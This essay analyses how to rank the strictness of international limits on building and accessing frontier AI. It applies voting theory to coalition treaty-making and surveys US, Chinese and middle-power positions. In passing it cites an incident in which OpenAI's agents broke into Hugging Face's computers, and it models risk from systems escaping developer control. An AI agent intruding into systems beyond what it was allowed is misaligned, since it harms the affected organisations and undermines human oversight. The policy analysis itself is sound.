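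A ranking of countries by overall stringency can depend on how much weight each type of policy gets. *Measuring environmental policy stringency* (Galeotti, Salini and Verdolini, 2020) gives 19 countries separate average scores for 1995 to 2009, on a scale from 0 to 10, for market-based policies, such as taxes, and for other policies, such as emission limits. Denmark (4.72, 6.06) scores higher than the Netherlands (3.12, 4.81) on both, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Spain (5.23, 2.54) scores higher than the Netherlands on market-based policies but lower on the others, so it ranks higher overall only if market-based policies get more than about 52% of the weight.

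The 19 countries form 171 pairs. Dominance is enough to compare the countries in 112 of them, but the other 59, about a third, can't be ranked by strictness without choosing a weight. The proportion could be higher for AI regimes if negotiators often traded one kind of limit for the other.

The OECD's method would also be hard to apply to limits on building frontier AI. The method bases its scale on policies governments already have, and hardly any of those are binding limits on building, so the panel would have to invent most of the scale.

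Indices of technology policy often use equal weights, as Schwab and colleagues do when they average six scores for each AI middle power. Equal weights are also a choice, though they look neutral. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a comparison of laws against misinformation, weights government powers by severity, with 2 points for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. A government that could only imprison people would get 5 points from these powers, the same as one that could remove content and issue fines. With equal weights, the second government would score twice as high. The analysts' regional findings held when they tried equal weights, but they warn that other weights could change the scores of individual jurisdictions.

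### Measuring regimes by the risk they remove

A defender of the single scale can reply that if limits on AI are meant to prevent a catastrophe, the natural measure of a regime is how much it lowers the chance of one. This gives a single number, in percentage points of risk, and nobody has to choose weights by taste.

Another advantage of the measure is that it gives no weight to unenforced rules, however strict their wording, because they remove no risk. It can also account for the technical links between limits on building frontier AI and limits on access to it.

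Let *L* be the chance of a catastrophe in which a system escapes its developer's control, and *M* the chance of one in which people misuse a model they have obtained. Suppose, generously, that each point on the building scale removes a tenth of *L* and each point on the access scale removes a tenth of *M*. Then:

Risk removed by A = 0.8*L* + 0.2*M*

Risk removed by B = 0.3*L* + 0.7*M*

A removes more risk only if *L* is greater than *M*. The earlier weight reappears as *L*/(*L* + *M*), the share of the risk that comes from loss of control.

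The table uses invented numbers. In every row the total risk of a catastrophe is 5%.

| Estimate | Removed by A | Removed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control 4%, misuse 1% | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Loss of control 1%, misuse 4% | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Loss of control 1%, misuse 4%, but A removes 60% of misuse risk | 3.2 points | 3.1 points |

In the last row, A's strict cap prevents so many dangerous models that there is much less to misuse. A then comes out slightly ahead even for someone who thinks misuse is four times as likely as loss of control. The measure captures the link between the limits, but only with another uncertain estimate.

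Nobody can give these numbers with much confidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from China, Britain and elsewhere, traces catastrophic risk to loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It calls the conditions that could trigger such risks "insufficiently understood".

Environmental regulators are better placed, because they can study harm that has already happened. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* reports that most of the measured benefits of regulation come from reducing fine particles in the air. That gives governments a reason to give particle limits a large weight. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes from which to calculate *L* and *M*.

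The risk measure is still better than choosing a weight by taste, because people can correct a wrong estimate. The attack on Hugging Face is some reason to raise *L*, and a well-documented case of terrorists using an open-weight model would be a reason to raise *M*. So the defence turns a conceptual problem into an empirical one, but until the evidence improves, two careful people can still disagree about whether A or B is stricter.

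Environmental economists have also tried measuring stringency by its results. Brunel and Levinson's earlier working paper, *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, proposed an emissions-based measure that researchers could calculate separately for each pollutant. Galeotti and colleagues calculated a version for carbon dioxide, which compares a country's actual emissions with those expected from its mix of industries. Its correlation with the OECD index was only 0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Denmark ranked first of the 19 countries on the OECD index but 13th on the emissions measure, while France ranked 11th on the OECD index and second on the emissions measure.

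France's nuclear power stations probably explain part of this, since they keep its emissions low whatever its environmental laws require. AI risk could also fall for reasons unrelated to any limit, such as a chip shortage. To judge how much a regime reduced risk, the panel would have to estimate what would have happened without it.

The risk measure also ignores fairness and lost benefits. If one regime capped training for everyone, and another let existing developers continue but denied chips to all newcomers, the two would get the same score as long as each reduced risk by 3 points. Pakistan would presumably call the second regime gatekeeping. A regime's score also wouldn't fall if it kept useful models from clinics.

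A defender of the risk scale can rightly say that "strict" never meant "fair" or "worthwhile", but in ordinary speech a strict rule does restrict people. Better containment of a developer's own agents might remove a lot of risk while hardly restricting anyone, whereas a ban on AI mathematics tutors would restrict many people and remove almost no risk. On the risk scale, the containment rule is stricter. A health minister in Nairobi therefore can't use that scale to find out how much a regime would restrict her hospitals.

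### When one number is harmless

Combining the two scores into a single number does no harm when they rise and fall together. If every regime with tighter building limits also has access limits at least as tight, the regimes rank in the same order under any positive weights.

It is also harmless when everyone using the number accepts the weight, as the members of one government's risk committee might. They needn't agree exactly, since a group whose weights on building run from 0.6 to 0.9 will agree that A is stricter than B because all of them are above 0.5. Delegations with opposed interests are less likely to fall on the same side of 0.5, so the result of a vote between A and B would depend on who was voting.

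### What each score hides

Each of the two scores summarises different kinds of restriction. The AI Diffusion Framework put heavy restrictions on chips but exempted open-weight models. Another regime might allow free trade in chips but ban the publication of strong models. A panel could give both regimes a 5 for access, but the first would hurt a data-centre company in Malaysia, while the second would hurt developers in Latin America who build on open models.

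The access score also depends on the country. When the United States dropped the framework, access became looser for some states and tighter for others. Switzerland escaped a national quota, but buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia lost an exemption for small orders.

A single measure of stringency can also hide differences in legal force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records legal force separately because a voluntary recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct. For example, OpenAI's promise to halt development above a critical threshold could be worded exactly like a statute, but OpenAI would still be free to change the promise.

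Splitting the scores further leaves fewer pairs that can be ranked, though. If the scores were unrelated, dominance would rank half of all pairs with two scores, a quarter with three, and only one in 32 with six. A panel that separated everything would give accurate descriptions but almost no comparisons. It seems reasonable to score limits separately when the people affected would disagree about trading one for the other, and to combine limits that usually rise and fall together.

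### What to report instead

Some recent AI indices discourage readers from relying on a single ranking. The World Internet Conference assesses 24 countries on six dimensions and warns against reading the results as a ranking of their ability to govern AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) publishes rankings but advises reading them alongside the underlying evidence.

A panel scoring limits on AI should first record the size of any cap, the number of chips a buyer can get without a licence, which weights developers may publish, who is exempt, and whether the rules are binding. It could then give one score for building and separate scores for access to chips, weights and hosted models. If a rule treats groups of countries differently, each group needs its own access scores.

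When someone compares two regimes, they should say whether one dominates. If neither does, they can report the weight at which the ranking changes. With two scores, that weight on building limits is:

gap on access ÷ (gap on access + gap on building)

For A and B, this is 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or 0.5. For A and a third regime that scores (7, 7), it is 5 ÷ (5 + 1), or about 0.83, so only someone who gave very little weight to access limits would call A stricter. An estimate of the risk removed can accompany these figures, as long as it includes the values of *L* and *M* it is based on.

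Whether the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter than the AI Diffusion Framework depends on the country. The treaty is stricter on building, since the framework had no cap on training. If Switzerland joined the treaty, it could buy chips without a national quota as long as it accepted inspection, which is probably looser than the framework's rules on chips. If Switzerland stayed out, members would normally refuse to sell it any AI chips. Considering only chips and training, the treaty is therefore stricter than the framework if Switzerland stays out, but neither is stricter on both if Switzerland joins.

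## What limits would result if more states took part in setting them?

Many pairs of regimes cannot be ranked on a single scale, so it makes more sense to ask which limits a larger group of states would choose. The answer depends on which states join, how the group votes, and whether the United States and China would accept the result.

### Voting on one kind of limit

The outcome is fairly easy to predict when states set only one kind of limit. For example, three states might want 2, 3 and 4 on the ten-point building scale, where a higher score is stricter, and each might like a proposal less the further it is from its own wish. The states that want 2 and 3 would then both choose 3 over anything stricter, and the states that want 3 and 4 would both choose 3 over anything looser, so the median wish beats every alternative. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948, and it holds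 for any odd number of voters whose preferences follow this pattern.

A state gains no extra influence by wanting something more extreme. If the state that wants 4 wanted 10 instead, the group would still choose 3. New members change the result only if more of them join on one side of the median than on the other. Two newcomers that wanted 8 and 9 would raise the group's choice from 3 to 4, while two that wanted 0 and 10 would leave it at 3.

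### Seven states and two kinds of limit

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each state also has a preferred limit on access, so (2,8) means 2 on building and 8 on access. A club of three states prefers (2,8), (3,7) and (4,6), which are mild limits on building and tight ones on access. If the club votes on each kind of limit separately, it settles on the two medians, (3,7).

Four more states then join. Three want (8,2), (7,3) and (9,4). The hypothesis predicts this split, although few of the September speeches fit it. The fourth state puts growth first and wants (1,1). The table shows the medians in bold.

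| Group | Wishes on building | Wishes on access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club of three | 2, **3**, 4 | 6, **7**, 8 | (3,7) |
| Seven, with a growth-first state | 1, 2, 3, **4**, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, **4**, 6, 7, 8 | (4,4) |
| Seven, with a risk-averse state instead | 2, 3, 4, **7**, 8, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4, **6**, 7, 8, 8 | (7,6) |

The larger group tightens limits on building by one point and loosens limits on access by three. The result is stricter overall only if limits on building get more than 75% of the weight.

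In the last row, a risk-averse state that wants (8,8) replaces the growth-first one. The group still has seven members, but the result is now (7,6), which is tighter than (4,4) on both kinds of limit. The result therefore depends more on which states join than on how many. If all four newcomers had wanted (3,7), the result wouldn't have changed.

One replacement moves the median for building from 4 to 7 because nobody in the group wants 5 or 6. Among 190 governments there would probably be fewer such gaps, so a single state would seldom shift the median this much, though a bloc of thirty could.

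### Votes on whole packages

The group could also vote on both kinds of limit at once, in which case another package can defeat (4,4). Suppose each state prefers the package closer to its ideal point, measured in a straight line. In the first group of seven, (5,5) then beats (4,4) by six votes to one.

The state that wants (8,2) shows why. Moving to (5,5) narrows its gap on building from four points to three and widens its gap on access from two points to three. Straight-line distance gives more weight to the larger gap, so the state gains overall. The club's members gain in the same way on access, and only the growth-first state loses.

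However, that lopsided vote depends on how states measure distance. If each state added its gaps on the two scales, six of them would be indifferent between the packages, and the growth-first state would decide the vote in favor of (4,4).

With straight-line distance, (5,5) also loses to another package. The club and the growth-first state prefer (3,6), which wins by four votes to three. But (3,6) loses to (4,4), also by four to three, and (4,4) loses to (5,5), so majority voting alone can't choose among the three.

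Charles Plott showed in 1967 that one package rarely beats all the others. With an odd number of voters, the winning package normally has to be one voter's ideal point, with the other voters balanced in pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. The club of three meets this condition because its ideal points lie on a straight line, with (3,7) in the middle. It therefore has a clear winner even if it votes on packages, while the larger group does not.

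Richard McKelvey, an American political scientist, added in 1976 that when no package beats all the others, a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other. Whoever sets the order of votes then has great power. If the chair of the seven-state group wanted tight limits on access, the chair could hold a vote between (5,5) and (4,4), then one between (3,6) and (5,5), and close the meeting at (3,6), which is almost what the club had before anyone joined. A chair who wanted loose limits on access could finish with (6,3), which also beats (5,5) by four to three.

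Real diplomats would notice what the first chair was doing. Four of the seven states prefer (4,4) to (3,6), and they could stop the chair by voting against (5,5) at the start, but only if they knew what was coming next.

### Why separate votes are more stable

If the seven states may change only one kind of limit at a time, the cycle stops. From (5,5), one vote lowers the building score to 4 and another lowers the access score to 4. The group returns to (4,4) and stays there, because no change to a single score can win a majority.

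The political scientists Gerald Kramer, in 1972, and Kenneth Shepsle, in 1979, explained how voting on one issue at a time can produce this stability. The rule excludes package deals that would upset the settlement. Shepsle called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, meaning that it lasts because of the voting rules. If the rules allowed votes on packages, another package might defeat it.

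In this example, six of the seven states would prefer (5,5) to the stable outcome. Something similar could happen if governments negotiated a cap on training at one conference while chip exporters met at another. Governments could not trade a tighter cap for looser chip controls at either meeting, even if most of them wanted to.

Separate votes also give a clear result only if what a state wants on one kind of limit doesn't depend on the other. It often will depend on it, because a working cap on building means fewer dangerous models to keep from people. Suppose that most states think either kind of protection is enough, and want the two scores to add up to 10. They start at (2,2). If they vote on building first, they raise that score to 8 and have no reason to change the limits on access, so they end at (8,2). If they vote on access first, they end at (2,8). The majority would be equally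 content with either result, but a data centre company in Malaysia would not. Negotiators could reduce this problem by asking each government what limits on access it would want with a strict cap and without one.

### Wide treaties and shallow ones

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so a majority can't impose one on the rest. Suppose the first group of seven needs unanimity and starts with no limit on building, a score of 0. The growth-first state wants 1 and would reject any score above 2, because it would be further from 1 than no limit is. The least willing member of the original club wanted 2 and would have accepted anything up to 4. The club could therefore have agreed on 3, which the growth-first state would block in the larger group.

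In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) looked for a way around the usual argument that wide membership makes for shallow commitments. They argue that an organisation can reach a much higher level of cooperation if it admits states in sequence, starting with the keenest, instead of all together. They use Shepsle's idea of a structure-induced equilibrium to describe the result, and they tested their claims on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements. In the EU, for example, a country that wants to join has to adopt the existing body of EU law.

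For AI, the drawback is that the founders' rules on access would stay in place along with their rules on building. If the club fixed (3,7) and then admitted only states that accepted it, membership could grow to seven without any change on access, even though four of the seven would have voted for much looser access as founders. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would work roughly like this, because its two founders, the United States and China, decide which other states to admit.

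Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off does not exist for a broad class of problems. He traces it to the assumption that all members must set their policies at the same level. In his model, self-interested states bargain over an agreement that lets them choose different levels, and the trade-off disappears. The growth-first state could join at 1 while the others accepted 3, so they would not have to lower their level to admit it. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did something like this by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply.

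A cap on training probably doesn't belong to Gilligan's class of problems. Developers can train models abroad, so the member with the loosest cap could attract training runs that the others forbid. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* opens with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that a single loophole could undermine AI governance everywhere. Chip quotas have a similar weakness, because buyers in a country with a generous quota can resell chips abroad. Letting states' obligations differ seems safer for things like membership fees, research funding and the number of inspections, where one state's lighter duty doesn't undo another's effort.

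States would also have to negotiate any differences in terms. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a uniform agreement wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, however much each gives up by complying. Separate agreements fit each state better, but states have to negotiate many more of them. A treaty that offered every member cheap chips for accepting a cap would give Malawi more than necessary, since it has no frontier training to give up, and might still not offer enough to a country that hopes to host such training.

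Evidence from trade gives some support to the older view. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a working paper on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, finds that membership increased actual trade, as opposed to what members had promised, most when there were fewest members. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off is present in a group's initial agreement, because large groups disagree more, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. A treaty on frontier AI would be an initial agreement, which is a reason for pessimism. But trade is a loose comparison, since a country that stays out of a trade agreement doesn't endanger the members.

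The word "shallow" is also harder to apply when an agreement sets two kinds of limit. In the move from (3,7) to (4,4), new members make the agreement deeper on building and shallower on access. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that the supposed dilemma is too simple and probably misleading, because the depth of an agreement has several dimensions.

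### The American refusal

The discussion so far has assumed that every state has an equal say and takes part willingly. The United States has said it would not take part willingly. At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that his country "totally rejects" any scheme of global control over superintelligence, the Trump administration's word for AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes him saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator".

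He rejected limits on building in particular, saying that American efforts to keep the frontier safe meant there was "not a reason to pause its further development", according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He advised other governments to regulate for their own people, as Congress would for Americans, but that is little help to a government whose people face risks from models trained in California.

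The developers who spoke at the same meeting wanted more than their government did. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for common testing standards, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to make biological weapons. Britain and France also supported international action, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

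The American position looks lasting. Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and repeated it at a summit in New Delhi the following February, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In November 2026, President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

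### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries with frontier developers, announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents after Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence.

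A channel like this could prevent a disaster. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. But the announcements don't define an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, who asks whether the term covers a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in the article that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

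The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. Bessent also said that American companies must keep their lead over China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. None of these agreements limits what anyone may train, and no third country has a part in them.

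### When the leaders can walk out

In the seven-state example, suppose that the states wanting (2,8) and (3,7) are the two with frontier developers, and that limits stay at their present (1,6) if talks fail. Both states would leave the talks rather than accept (4,4), because (1,6) is closer to what each of them wants. They would reject (7,6) for the same reason.

The other five could still get a small change, because both leaders would prefer (3.5, 6.5) to no agreement. But that is only half a point from the club's old result on each scale, so the right to leave removes most of the effect of four extra votes.

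The example is unfair to China on access. China campaigns against export restrictions, so its real position is closer to the newcomers', and it might vote with them for freer trade in chips. But even if a majority that included China voted that way, Washington would still decide whether to license exports of Nvidia's chips.

Leaders can also sign an agreement and leave it later. In July 2026 Finke looked at how an agreement to limit frontier AI might end. He imagines one signed by China and all the members of NATO. That would be 33 states, 31 of them without frontier developers, but India, Brazil and all of Africa would be outside it. He expects the signatories to press other countries to join.

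Finke surveyed eight agreements on weapons and the environment, and found that none of them stated conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mostly dealt with what happens when one member wants to leave. For AI he considers several ways of deciding when to raise the cap:

- A fixed term followed by a conference that votes on renewal is easy to check, but companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the time preparing to race.
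- Approval by a council of experts follows the real danger more closely, but a government might weigh the risks differently, for instance by caring more about unemployment than about systems that escape control.
- With no condition at all, the cap would last until every member agreed to end it, even if the danger had passed.

He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start, would set the conditions for safe development. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in about 72% of the 86 international agreements examined in one study.

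The right to withdraw would matter most in a vote on renewal. If each of the 33 members had one vote, the other 31 could keep the cap in place against the wishes of both the United States and China, but either could then leave. Finke assumes for his main scenario that nobody could physically stop a great power from training, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be a loss of reputation. He therefore ranks protecting sovereignty above making it easy to check whether a condition has been met. He adds that reputation would matter more if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries without it, which he calls uncertain.

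### What other states could offer or withhold

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, by Abungu, Malonza and Adan, argues that India, Singapore, Brazil and other states outside the frontier have more influence than this suggests. Developers may train models in data centres there. Workers in some of these countries rate models' answers, and developers use the ratings to train models to behave better. Local companies could also develop open models into more dangerous ones, so their governments' rules would matter to everyone.

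States without frontier developers have several sorts of influence over these limits. A government that hosts a data centre can attach safety conditions to it, but the developer may choose another host. Developers can move the work of rating model outputs even more easily, and AI systems can do some of it. Rules on modifying open models might prevent harm, but they give a government little to bargain with unless others fear what would happen without them.

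Abungu, Malonza and Adan also note that developing countries helped shape international rules on climate change and on patents, where they argued that public health should come before intellectual property. The same influence could work against a cap, though, if these countries decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes a different opportunity for South Korea, Singapore and India, which it calls technological swing states. The United States and China can't reliably check each other's AI abilities or promises, so a capable country that both trust could audit and certify AI systems. Tran also describes these states as delaying commitments and siding selectively with each power. An auditor could be valuable under a treaty with inspections, but the role gives a country little power to bring about such a treaty. A government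 that sides selectively may also use its influence to get chips for itself without changing other countries' access.

The most direct way to pressure the leaders would be to make having no agreement worse for them. American limits on access work partly because other countries help, especially those that make chips and chipmaking machines. Suppose that in the seven-state example, the limits without this help would be (1,3) instead of (1,6). Both leaders would then prefer (4,4) to having no agreement. The state that wants (2,8) would still reject (7,6).

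Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are best placed to make that threat, but they have strong reasons not to. They rely on the United States for their defence, and their companies earn a lot from the AI boom.

Hosts are also exposed because they need American chips to host anything. On 16 November 2026, the US government announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them there, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so an American company can still build in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company needs.

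Malaysia would keep control of the land and electricity for such a project. If only Malaysia demanded safety conditions, the company could go to Thailand. If all five countries demanded the same conditions, the company would have fewer places to go, but each country would be tempted to offer an exception to win the business.
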